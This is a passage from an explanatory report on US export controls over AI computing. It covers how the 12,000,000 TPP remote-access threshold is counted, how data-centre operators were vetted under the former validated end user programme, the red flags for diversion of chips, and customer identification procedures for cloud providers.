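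TPP can also overstate the training capacity of the newest hardware. The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster, but the two chips perform about the same at 8 and 16 bits, the formats most large training runs use. A customer with 223 B300s is over the threshold but has only about two-thirds of the training capacity of one with 334 B200s.

### Adding up one group's rentals

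Suppose the Johor company from the earlier examples also runs a data hall in Batam, Indonesia, and manages both sites as one pool, moving customers' jobs to wherever chips are free. Companies in a Shanghai group have obtained computing capacity from it in several ways.

| Customer | Site | Chips | TPP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's Singapore subsidiary | Johor | 320 H100s | 5,066,240 | Yes |
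| A second subsidiary | Batam | 96 B200s | 3,456,000 | Yes |
| The group's games studio, through a reseller | Johor | 256 H100s | 4,052,992 | Yes |
| An Australian university, through the same reseller | Johor | 256 H100s | 4,052,992 | No |
| The group's online shop, only to rank products | Johor | 200 H100s | 3,166,400 | No, if reported to BIS |

The counted rentals total 12,575,232 TPP, so the service needs a licence. If the operator left out any one of the three, the total would fall below the threshold. The operator can calculate the total correctly only if it knows that the three companies have the same parent.

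The reseller's account covers 512 chips, but only the half that the studio uses counts toward the total. The studio's half counts because the rule covers indirect access. If the reseller refuses to identify its customers, the operator cannot tell the studio's chips from the university's and would be wise to count all 512.

Batam counts because the sites are linked. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which lists shared resources, balanced workloads "and" replicated data. An operator could argue that the "and" requires all three, so two halls with a shared backup system but separate job queues would not be linked. Holland & Knight describe linked sites as operating as "a single pooled resource", which suggests a similar reading. If the Johor company ran its halls separately, it would count 9,119,232 TPP in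 Johor and 3,456,000 in Batam, and neither would reach the threshold.

The operator can leave the online shop's chips out of the total only while the shop uses them for recommendations and nothing else. According to Holland & Knight, the exception is for tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommending products, services or content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. If the shop also trained a chatbot on its 200 chips, it would seem to lose the exception, and the operator should add all 200 to the total.

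It is less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power of unrelated restricted-country customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in one hall. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies", so the wording supports counting the two customers either separately or together. Combining them would trigger a licence requirement even though each is about half the permitted size. Until BIS clarifies this, an operator should track the total for all its restricted-country customers as well as for each group, and get advice before the combined total passes 12,000,000.

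### Capacity that changes from hour to hour

Cloud customers often pay for a guaranteed minimum and use more when other customers' machines are idle. A contract might guarantee 300 H100s and allow up to 1,000, while the customer uses 350 on average. The average use is about 5.5 million TPP, and the maximum is about 15.8 million.

The rule's wording favours counting the most computing power a customer can use, rather than its average use. National Law Review quotes the test as whether the data centre "is providing or will provide access to" more than the threshold amount, and Jones Day refers to "accessible" computing power. A customer has access to 1,000 chips if it can use them at any time, even if it seldom does. Measuring average use would also require an averaging period, which aggregate TPP doesn't include because it is the sum of the chips' peak ratings. Leaving chips idle or running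 them inefficiently therefore doesn't reduce a customer's total.

The operator can fix the ceiling on a customer's computing power by setting a quota in the software that assigns jobs to chips. A quota of 750 H100s keeps a restricted customer just below the threshold at all times and leaves a record that an auditor can check. If the customer draws on a shared pool with no quota, it is safer to count the whole pool.

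The unit also does not measure how long the access lasts. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for two weeks has access to 79 million TPP, far over the threshold, and performs about 2.4 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a full year stays under the threshold and needs no licence, but at the same speed it performs about 9 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times as many.

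A limit on chip-hours would remove that oddity, but it would be harder to apply when the chips are sold, because the seller can find out how many chips a data centre will give a customer but usually can't know how many months the customer will stay. Speed also matters in itself, since a developer that finishes a run in two weeks can correct its mistakes and start again while a slower competitor is waiting for its first result.

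### Serving finished models

Running a finished model, known as inference, uses the same chips as training, and the rule counts their TPP the same way. The count is simple when a company from a restricted country rents whole servers for its own chatbot. It is harder when a provider in Singapore, for example, runs a model on its own cluster and sells answers to thousands of businesses, some of them Chinese, because the provider has to work out the Chinese businesses' share of the TPP.

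Suppose the provider serves all its customers from 4,000 B200s, which have a combined 144 million TPP. If Chinese businesses account for 5 percent of the work, their share equals 200 chips, or 7.2 million TPP. At 10 percent it is 14.4 million, which is over the threshold. But any chip in the cluster could in principle handle a request from any of those businesses, so a very literal reading of "access" would attribute all 144 million TPP to them. A provider with a single small Chinese client would then need a licence, which BIS can hardly have intended for a rule about "significant volumes" of computing. It is more sensible to measure the Chinese businesses' share of the work at the busiest hour, and a provider that does this should write down the method and apply it consistently. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access".

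TPP also measures capacity for inference less well than capacity for training. When a language model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's numbers from memory than doing arithmetic. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so 750 H200s can serve noticeably more users than 750 H100s, but the rule counts them as equal.

### Splitting between accounts and providers

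Opening several accounts with one operator does not help a customer stay below the threshold if the operator discovers that the accounts belong together. Splitting the work between unconnected operators is more effective. A group with 700 H100s at each of two companies has about 22 million TPP in total, but each operator's records would correctly show it below the threshold.

How much the group gains depends on the type of work. To train one large model, chips must exchange huge amounts of data at short intervals, which is much slower between distant buildings than within one hall. Some training methods exchange data less often, but using a single cluster is still easier. But a developer can run many smaller experiments, or serve a model to the public, from separate sites with little loss.

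Splitting a single run may also create the link that the group was trying to avoid. If the tenant's software connects its servers at the two companies and balances the work between them, the arrangement arguably fits the definition of linked data centres, even if the operators have never dealt with each other. Neither operator would normally know about the link, so the licence requirement might have no practical effect. An operator can improve its position by having tenants declare any computing they combine with capacity elsewhere.

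### How the threshold compares with earlier ones

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one end user without a licence. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), exporters could split the total across any number of shipments.

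The limit of 12,000,000 is less than half of that, but the two measure different things. The exception counted hardware delivered in a calendar year, so a buyer could use it again each January and own about 5,100 H100s after three years. It was also closed to restricted destinations. The new threshold counts the access that restricted-country companies have at any one time, and it does not reset. (The Diffusion Rule used TPP to ration whole countries as well. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes cumulative caps for dozens of "middle tier" countries, among them India, Israel and Poland.)

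Converting the other thresholds into H100s shows roughly how they compare in size. The figures for total operations assume a 90-day run at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Threshold | What it measures | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Access for restricted-country companies | 758 |
| Diffusion Rule exception | Chips delivered to one end user in a year | 1,700 |
| Egan and Heim's proposal (2023) | Operations needed for a model like GPT-4 | 6,800 |
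| BIS guidance of May 2025 | Data centres above 10 megawatts | 7,000 |
| 2023 executive order, for models | 10^26 operations | 32,000 |
| 2023 executive order, for clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |

The best argument for a low threshold is that it makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by splitting their computing across smaller rentals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which favours the controls, estimates that Chinese developers rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in clusters suitable for frontier work. They would need roughly 1,600 unconnected rentals to keep all of that below the present threshold. With a threshold of 7,000 H100s, they would need about 170, which a determined group of companies might manage. It also reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. If both figures are roughly right,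 most of this computing power is in clusters many times larger than the present threshold. A higher threshold would therefore still catch most current arrangements, but developers could more easily rearrange them to avoid it.

A low threshold also covers work outside the largest training runs. Developers test ideas on small clusters before starting a big run, and they improve finished models with further training that may need much less computing power than the original run. A strong model can also come from a far smaller run than its rivals', as DeepSeek-V3 did.

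The main argument for a higher threshold is that the lower one also covers customers with no interest in frontier AI. Twenty-eight servers with B300 chips are enough to cross it, and a Chinese bank or drug company could rent that many. Each such customer needs a licence application, which leaves officials less time for the customers that worry them most. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the problem grows as chips improve, because fewer servers are enough to cross it. But better training methods also get more out of each operation, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year.

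The right threshold depends on the aim. A government that wants to deny computing power to particular countries has good reason to set a low threshold, since the restricted companies can combine many small rentals. For Egan and Heim's purpose of spotting frontier developers early, 12,000,000 TPP would be too low, because it would flag hundreds of ordinary cases along with a handful of important ones. A government could set two thresholds, a low one for companies from restricted countries and a much higher one for everyone else.

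## Vetting the operator before chips are shipped

Before shipping AI chips abroad, a seller has to decide whether to trust the company that will run them. Most of the seller's information at that stage comes from the operator, including its ownership chart, its customer list and its assurance that the building has enough power. A government can investigate further by sending inspectors, consulting its intelligence agencies and asking the host country for guarantees.

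BIS's most detailed published model for this kind of vetting is its former validated end user (VEU) programme for data centres. BIS opened the programme in October 2024, rewrote it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Holland & Knight and Katten report, abolished it along with that rule, so operators can no longer apply for approval or receive chips under it. The programme's questions are still a good checklist for exporters, who are now responsible for asking many of them.

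### How advance approval worked

BIS ordinarily licenses individual transactions, but under the VEU programme it approved the operator. Any exporter could then send the approved items to the approved sites without a licence for each shipment. BIS adapted the idea from an older "general" VEU programme for companies in China and India.

BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the section of the EAR that governed the programme, allowed an operator to use the chips only at its own facilities and to move them within a country only to another of its approved sites. Approval for one country did not apply to others.

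The programme covered countries for which advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) gives Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples. The Johor company from the earlier examples could not have applied in 2024, because shipments to Malaysia did not yet need a licence. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing would have made the company eligible, but BIS never enforced that rule. The programme had ended by the time BIS required a licence for Malaysia.

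BIS never enforced the strictest version of the programme. It gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the January 2025 changes and a year to meet the main security standards, but two days before the first deadline it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text still stayed in the published regulations until November 2026, so an operator or adviser who finds a copy should check its date.

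### What the operator had to put in its file

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* listed the contents of an application. In January 2025, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* added standards that an approved operator had to meet.

The applicant first had to give every name it traded under and a street address for each site, since BIS did not accept post-office boxes. It also had to disclose its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, any dealings with governments or armed forces, and its links with companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods.

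Under the 2025 standards, an approved operator had to report stakes held by restricted-country companies and debts owed to them. If its shares traded mainly on an allied country's stock exchange, it could leave out investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For an operator worth $10 billion, the lower figure was $1 million, so it had to report even a Chinese fund's 0.01 percent stake.

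The customer list covered current and potential customers. Potential customers matter more for a new data hall, because the operator already serves its current customers on other machines. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS at first asked every applicant for this list unless a law prevented disclosure. After January 2025, it asked only operators seeking approval for a single country.

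The applicant also had to explain why it needed the chips and how much computing power each use required. A reviewer can compare these amounts with the size of the order. Suppose the Johor company orders 1,600 chips, and its plan assigns 200 to a bank and 400 to a university. The reviewer can ask whether the remaining 1,000 are for a customer the company has not named or for demand it only hopes to find.

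BIS asked about both physical access to the building and machines and logical access, which means having an account with permission to use or manage the machines. Both matter because an administrator in another country can give a new user access to the cluster without entering the building. The 2025 standards forbade windows in server areas and required either a round-the-clock patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. The file also had to describe the network and its outside service providers, since a maintenance contractor can have as much access as an employee.

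For cybersecurity, the 2025 standards used the requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's baseline for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. BIS also required operators to restrict an interface to a narrow set of functions if someone could extract an advanced model's weights through it within six months. For a one-terabyte file of weights, the rule covers any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

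The operator's logging plan had to cover what the operator would record and monitor. A cloud provider also described its standard settings and how it managed tenants' accounts. These records can show which account used a machine and when, but on their own they cannot show who owns the company behind the account.

Under the 2025 standards, the operator had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a restricted country's government, military or intelligence service, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies from restricted countries needed extra vetting of their continuing ties. In South-East Asia, where many engineers have worked for Chinese technology companies, that could have meant investigating a large part of the workforce.

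The 2025 standards also required the operator to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from producers from restricted countries, including China, and on products that the US telecommunications regulator lists as security risks. An operator might therefore have had to replace working network switches before it could receive any American chips.

The operator's duty to report incidents began before the servers arrived. The operator and the chip provider had to agree a shipment security plan, and the operator had to report theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. The operator also needed procedures for investigating incidents inside the data centre and a verifiable way to dispose of old chips.

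Operators seeking approval for one country had to show they could verify that the chips had not left it. BIS suggested timing the chip's replies to a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because network congestion can also cause delay. The method works only if the reply comes from the chip being checked.

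Finally, someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the programme's restrictions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

### How the committee decided

The End-User Review Committee, which the Department of Commerce chaired and which included the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, decided each application. According to BIS, the committee considered the operator's record, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, its plans for future technology and its relationships with other companies. It also considered whether to inspect the site before approval.

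A company could not complete the process alone, because the committee also assessed the host country's export controls. The Federal Register explains that the applicant's national government would need to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely and securely. BIS's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), is less definite, stating only that the programme "may include" such assurances. The rule's explanation in the Federal Register carries more weight than a press release, and on that reading an operator with a faultless application could fail because its government was unwilling to give the assurances.

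If the committee agreed, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions. For example, the operator might have to promise not to provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. BIS was therefore ready to limit remote access through individual approvals two years before the November 2026 rule limited it generally. After a refusal, the operator's suppliers could still seek ordinary licences.

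After approval, the operator had to report any material change promptly, because BIS treated the application as a continuing statement of fact. Twice a year, the operator also had to report its inventory, how it was using its computing power, who its customers were and what they used.

Any approval would have been public, because BIS committed to identifying each approved data centre by name and location in the EAR. It also added a column to Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, the list of validated end users, to show which type of approval each company held. Katten's account of the programme's end mentions no operator that lost its status, which is weak evidence that there were few approvals or none. An exporter can check an operator's claim to past approval against the versions of Supplement No. 7 in force between October 2024 and November 2026, but a past approval no longer replaces a licence.

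### Universal and national approval

In January 2025 BIS split the programme in two. According to Mondaq, it did so partly because one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the computers, control access to them and use them.

Universal approval let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in many countries under one authorisation. National approval covered one country at a time and was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. It also required an arrangement between the host government and the United States, so an operator could lose its approval through no fault of its own if either government withdrew.

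BIS capped how much of its computing power a universal VEU could put in different places. It measured computing power as the total TPP of the advanced chips owned across the corporate group. The table applies the caps to an American group that owns the equivalent of one million H100s.

| Location | Limit | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50 percent | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and listed allies | 25 percent | 250,000 |
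| Any one country outside that group | 7 percent | 70,000 |

The group needed at least four countries to use its full 25 percent, since three could hold at most 21 percent. The caps also tied growth abroad to growth at home. To install 70,000 H100s in Malaysia, the group had to own another 930,000 elsewhere, a number only the largest cloud companies could hope to reach. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

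Mondaq reports that national VEUs faced limits on the quantity of chips available to them in each country. Unlike universal VEUs, they also had to supply the customer list and show that they could verify the chips' location. BIS evidently placed some of its trust in a universal applicant's home country. That makes sense for enforcement, because American officials can reach an American parent more easily than a local operator, but a reviewer learns little from the home country about who will use a particular data hall.

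### What an exporter does now

The Johor company's supplier must apply for a licence through BIS's online system and identify the parties, the goods and the intended use. According to Katten, when BIS reviews shipments to Malaysia and the other four newly added countries, it considers the host country's export controls and cooperation with BIS. The host government therefore still affects the outcome, although the operator no longer has to arrange for it to give assurances.

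BIS's paperwork estimate for the standard application form is 29.7 minutes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Establishing that the answers are true takes much longer. For that work, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published in May 2025, lists eleven red flags. Two of them concern data centres directly:

- The data centre "does not or cannot affirm it has the infrastructure" to operate the chips. BIS's examples of infrastructure are "power/energy, cooling capacity, or physical space".
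- A customer that provides IaaS "does not or cannot affirm" that its users "are not headquartered in the PRC", meaning the People's Republic of China. This applies wherever the provider is located.

Other warning signs help to identify buyers that may be fronts. The buyer may have little online presence, or the English version of its website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language. Its address may be a home, a virtual office or a building shared with a blacklisted company. A freight forwarder may be listed as the final recipient of a large order, or the servers' installation site may be unknown.

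Two further red flags are a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and a customer whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. Many honest AI cloud companies fit one of these descriptions because their industry has grown so fast. A seller that treated either flag as proof of smuggling would reject much of the market, but sellers still have to find an explanation for it. Mondaq (2025) warns that ignoring a red flag may be evidence that the seller had reason to know of a violation.

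BIS also recommends checking when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. A new customer should supply a copy of its business licence. The data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers and that the end user has permission to operate there. BIS considers it good practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor, and asks for extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

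The sample wording from May 2025 does not match the November 2026 rule, so a seller that still uses it has a problem.

| Test | Whose use counts | Type of use | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS red flag, May 2025 | Users headquartered in China | Any | None |
| Suggested IaaS attestation, May 2025 | Parties headquartered in a restricted country | Training AI models | None |
| §744.24, November 2026 | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country | Any, except commercial recommender systems | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |

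The suggested attestation has two gaps under the new rule. A provider could sign it truthfully while renting thousands of chips to a Shanghai company that only runs finished models. It could arguably also sign it while that company's Singapore subsidiary was training a new model, because the subsidiary is headquartered in Singapore. The red flag, by contrast, applies even to a provider with one small Chinese customer, whose use may need no licence. Exporters should rewrite their forms to ask about ultimate parents, every type of use, and the amount of computing power each customer rents.

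### The conditions for chips going to China

Under the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, export applications must include specific information about remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to users in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet several conditions.

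The exporter obtains a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and sends it to BIS. Those procedures must prevent remote access by prohibited users, including military and intelligence bodies. The exporter also lists any intended remote users that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This list of places is shorter than the full list of restricted countries, so the exporter would not have to list a remote user from Cambodia, for instance.

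If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not pass the weights of a model trained on them to a user the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must likewise verify that the recipient will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The application must also describe the site's physical security.

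An independent American laboratory must test a sample of chips from every shipment, but only for technical performance. The recipient describes its own KYC procedures, and no outside assessor has to confirm that it follows them. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses and promises to do so routinely. The value of the KYC condition depends heavily on how often BIS checks, because a recipient can describe excellent procedures without following them.

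Under the policy, a Chinese group's data centre in Shanghai may qualify for case-by-case review, while its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. A supplier therefore cannot assume that conditions accepted for a site in China will win approval for a Chinese-owned site elsewhere.

### Testing the file against the facility

Suppose the Johor company's file for 200 eight-chip servers contains a business licence, an ownership chart with only Malaysian names, a letter from the electricity supplier and a signed statement about its customers. The shipment could still be a mistake even if every document is genuine.

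Power is a good first check because the seller can do it without visiting the site. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, the 1,600 chips need roughly 2.2 megawatts. A building with a one-megawatt connection cannot run them all, so some are probably going elsewhere or waiting for an upgrade. A three-megawatt connection would be enough, but the operator might have shown the same letter to three suppliers, each about to ship 200 servers. The seller therefore needs to know how much of the power is already committed, including to orders from its competitors.

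Electricity bills are also useful after delivery. If the site was supposed to be running all 1,600 chips but its power use hardly rises, the seller should ask where the chips are. The operator may have failed to find customers, so a low bill does not prove that the chips were diverted, and a high bill shows only that some equipment is running.

A site visit can establish that the building exists, has suitable cooling and is ready for the servers. After installation, a visitor can also look at the servers, but counting cabinets is a weak test because the server cases inside may be empty or hold older hardware. In a stronger test, an auditor compares the serial numbers on the shipping list with those on the machines, and preferably also with those read electronically from the chips.

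The auditor does not have to inspect every server. If 20 of the 200 are missing, a random check of 20 has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 50 has a more than 99 percent chance. If only one is missing, however, a check of 50 has just a 25 percent chance of finding the gap. These figures assume that the auditor chooses which servers to check and gives no warning. They do not hold if the operator chooses, or has a week to bring machines back from another site.

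Even a perfect serial-number audit cannot detect remote use. All 200 servers could be in place in Johor while a Shanghai company uses every one of them. The auditor needs tenant contracts and access records to find that out.

Financial statements can reveal a hidden customer before any chips ship. At an assumed $300,000 each, 200 servers cost $60 million. If the Johor company has $2 million in capital and no bank loan, someone else is paying. The money may be a large advance from a future tenant, which is a common way to finance a data centre. If that tenant belongs to a Chinese group, the advance may change the legal position, because according to Holland & Knight, BIS reads §744.23 to cover a restricted-country company that is the purchaser "directly or indirectly". The seller should therefore trace the source of the money as well as the ownership of the shares, and ask for the loan agreements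 and large customer contracts behind the accounts.

The checks work best in combination. To pass all of them, a dishonest operator would need a real building with spare power, the right machines on the day of the audit and a believable source of money. These are hard to arrange for someone who wants to resell servers quickly, but much easier for an operator that really runs the data centre and has lied only about its tenant.

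### Approving the operator or licensing each shipment

BIS justified the VEU programme partly on grounds of speed, explaining in 2024 that operators would meet demanding requirements "up front" and exporters could then ship without multiple individual licences. This would spare a company that adds servers every month from several suppliers a long series of applications, but a company that builds one hall and fills it once would go through a heavier examination to avoid a single licence. King & Spalding called the application hurdles significant even before BIS added the 2025 standards.

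Advance approval also allows a deeper review. Several departments could jointly examine the company's security, finances, staff and expected customers, which would be hard to justify for every delivery of servers. Several agencies can also review a licence application, but it concerns a particular transaction, and the exporter preparing it lacks a government's power to investigate. The exporter may also hesitate to press a customer that could buy from a competitor.

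The usual objection to advance approval is that an operator can change its owners or tenants after the committee has approved it, while exporters continue to ship. The twice-yearly reports would have limited this risk only partly. The report for January to June was due on 15 July, so a dishonest operator that began diverting chips in early January would not have had to account for them for more than six months. If it received 200 servers a month, about 1,200 more could have arrived by then.

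But licences also become outdated. BIS examines an operator when it orders more chips, which may not happen for years after one large order. The November 2026 rule requires a new licence if the use changes in a prohibited way, but this again relies on the operator to notice the change and tell BIS. For chips already installed, the VEU programme's regular reports and inspections would have given officials more information than a licence without those requirements.

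Approval can also end for reasons an operator cannot control. BIS removed three companies from the older VEU programme in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Limits on Exports of Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology to China* reports that three more were removed from the list for China, effective 31 December 2025. Withdrawal stops future shipments under the approval but does not bring back equipment already delivered. An operator that borrowed on the assumption of easy supply would still have to repay the loan.

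Advance approval works better for large operators that buy continually, if it expires after a year or two and covers only an agreed amount of growth. Case-by-case licensing suits a new operator with no record, and early shipments to it can provide one. BIS has kept a form of advance approval in the exception for preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. Elsewhere, an exporter can do something similar by keeping a full file on each operator, renewing it every year, and checking before each shipment that the owners, main tenants and available power have not changed.

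## Establishing who the tenant is and who owns it

The company that contracts with a tenant is usually the only one in the supply chain that can ask the tenant directly who it is. In a colocation hall that company is the operator, and in a rented cluster it is the cloud provider. BIS expects companies that receive chips to follow the EAR's KYC guidance, but wrote it mainly for exporters of goods, so the guidance gives little help with identifying a cloud customer.

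Two earlier American designs, Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal and the Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024, are more useful. An operator can combine them into a procedure that also produces the evidence BIS now wants chip sellers to collect.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover cloud companies with enough AI chips for a customer to exceed the proposed threshold, which is the computation needed to train a model like GPT-4. The checks would apply to customers of any nationality. Egan and Heim left open whether to include companies that sell hardware or train models on their own machines, and thought including them would probably require a new executive order.

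A provider may not know in advance how much computation a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because that much computation costs tens of millions of dollars and buying it usually involves negotiating with a sales team.

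The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, governing documents and tax number, along with the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also record aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. It would check these details against government registers and ask, in general terms, what the computing was for. If the customer was subletting, the provider would also investigate the sublessors.

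A *beneficial owner* is a person who owns or controls a company, whoever's name is on the paperwork. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers any individual who holds at least 25 percent of the ownership interests, directly or indirectly, or who exercises "substantial control" over the company.

Providers would report any customer that matched a government "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested factors come from official lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. Others require judgement. They include board members with significant ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing power than the best current models need. Providers would keep records of the customers above the threshold that they accepted or refused.

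Egan and Heim adapted most of this from banking:

| In banking | In the proposed scheme |
|---|---|
| Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 | Providers check customers above a threshold of computation |
| Banks report suspicious activity | Providers report customers that match a high-risk profile |
| The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the rules | A new unit in the Commerce Department enforces them |
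| Regulators fine banks that do not comply | Regulators fine providers and can order them to pause or stop a service |
| The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards | A similar body sets standards for computing |

A cloud provider sees less of its customer's activity than a bank does, so its report would depend more on who the customer is, and a mistake about identity would do more damage.

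Egan and Heim did not want identifying a customer to lead automatically to refusing service. They opposed a general ban on cloud access for Chinese companies because it could reduce American providers' market share and push China to build its own capacity. They proposed requiring a licence only for companies on the Entity List that wanted computing power above the threshold. Under their proposal, a Shanghai start-up that was not on any list could have rented a large cluster, though the provider would probably have had to report it. BIS chose a stricter approach in November 2026.

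### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The Commerce Department published its draft rule, whose title begins *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It was aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from. Since an attacker may need only one cheap server, the identification duties had no minimum rental size and would have applied to a student abroad renting a single machine as well as to a company training a frontier model.

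Every US provider of IaaS, including American resellers, would have needed a written customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. The provider first had to establish whether the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign, using the same two-part test of 25 percent ownership or substantial control. If everyone was American, it could stop there. Otherwise it had to obtain the following before opening the account:

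- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, which the provider would go on recording.

These details describe the account more than the company, while Egan and Heim's list is mostly about legal structure. An operator needs both, because a front company may have its incorporation papers in order while someone in another country pays its bills and logs in to its account.

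The provider could verify the details through documents, other means or both, as long as it could form a reasonable belief that it knew the true identity of the customer and its beneficial owners. The programme also had to cover failed verification by stating when the provider would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when the provider would close an existing account or monitor it more closely. The provider had to keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

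A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have needed its own programme. The American provider would have had to give the Commerce Department a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller was not running its programme properly, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days unless the reseller corrected the problem.

The draft would have required each provider to certify to the Commerce Department every year that it had reviewed and updated its programme. The department could have exempted providers with strong programmes for deterring abuse of their services. It could also have ordered providers to restrict or close accounts belonging to particular foreign persons, or accounts in a foreign jurisdiction that attackers used heavily. A separate part of the draft would have required providers to report certain large training runs by foreign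 customers.

President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI removed the basis for only part of the draft rule. The duty to identify foreign customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, which was not on his January 2025 list of revoked orders. The 2023 order had added the reports on training runs and an explicit instruction about foreign resellers, so those parts lost their most direct authority. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and a draft is not binding. American providers still have reason to check the Federal Register for a revived version, because the 2021 order gives the department grounds to issue one.

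The draft rule, if finalised, would have partly filled the gap that the November 2026 rule leaves for data centres inside the United States. A provider in Virginia would have had to identify a Shanghai customer, but would not have needed a licence to serve that customer. The draft would not have covered a Malaysian-owned operator selling time on its own machines, even if all the chips in them were American.

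### From application to decision

An operator should collect a tenant's details before it negotiates a price, since staff who have nearly closed a sale have a reason to overlook awkward answers. Most of the questions come from the two designs. The November 2026 rule adds where the tenant is headquartered, its ultimate parent, how much computing power it will receive and the people it will use that power for. Legal 500 advises companies to distinguish the customer named in the contract from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing. The application form should ask for an ownership chart that traces ownership to named individuals and shows each owner's percentage, voting rights and power to appoint directors. A director of the tenant should sign it.

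The operator then verifies the answers against sources the tenant does not control. It should itself download the company's entry from the official register, because a tenant can alter a copy it supplies. It can compare a director's passport with the person's face on a live call, and telephone the company on a number it found independently. Headquarters are harder to verify, since a registered address may be only an accountant's office. The operator can get better evidence by checking where the senior managers work, where the board meets and which office approves large payments.

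To trace the tenant's owners, the operator must work out ownership and control separately. It finds a person's share of the tenant by multiplying the percentages down the chain, so a woman who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of the tenant has an indirect stake of 30 percent. Control does not shrink in the same way. If she instead holds 51 percent of the votes in a company that holds 51 percent of a second company, which holds 51 percent of the tenant, she can decide every ordinary vote in the chain. She can do so even though her share of the tenant is only about 13 percent, well below the usual 25 percent test.

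Control can also come from rights that don't appear in a share register. An investor may have a veto over the budget, a loan that it can convert into shares, or an agreement that another shareholder will vote as it instructs. The operator should read the shareholders' agreement and ask about large loans. It can stop tracing ownership when it reaches individuals, a government or a listed company with no dominant shareholder.

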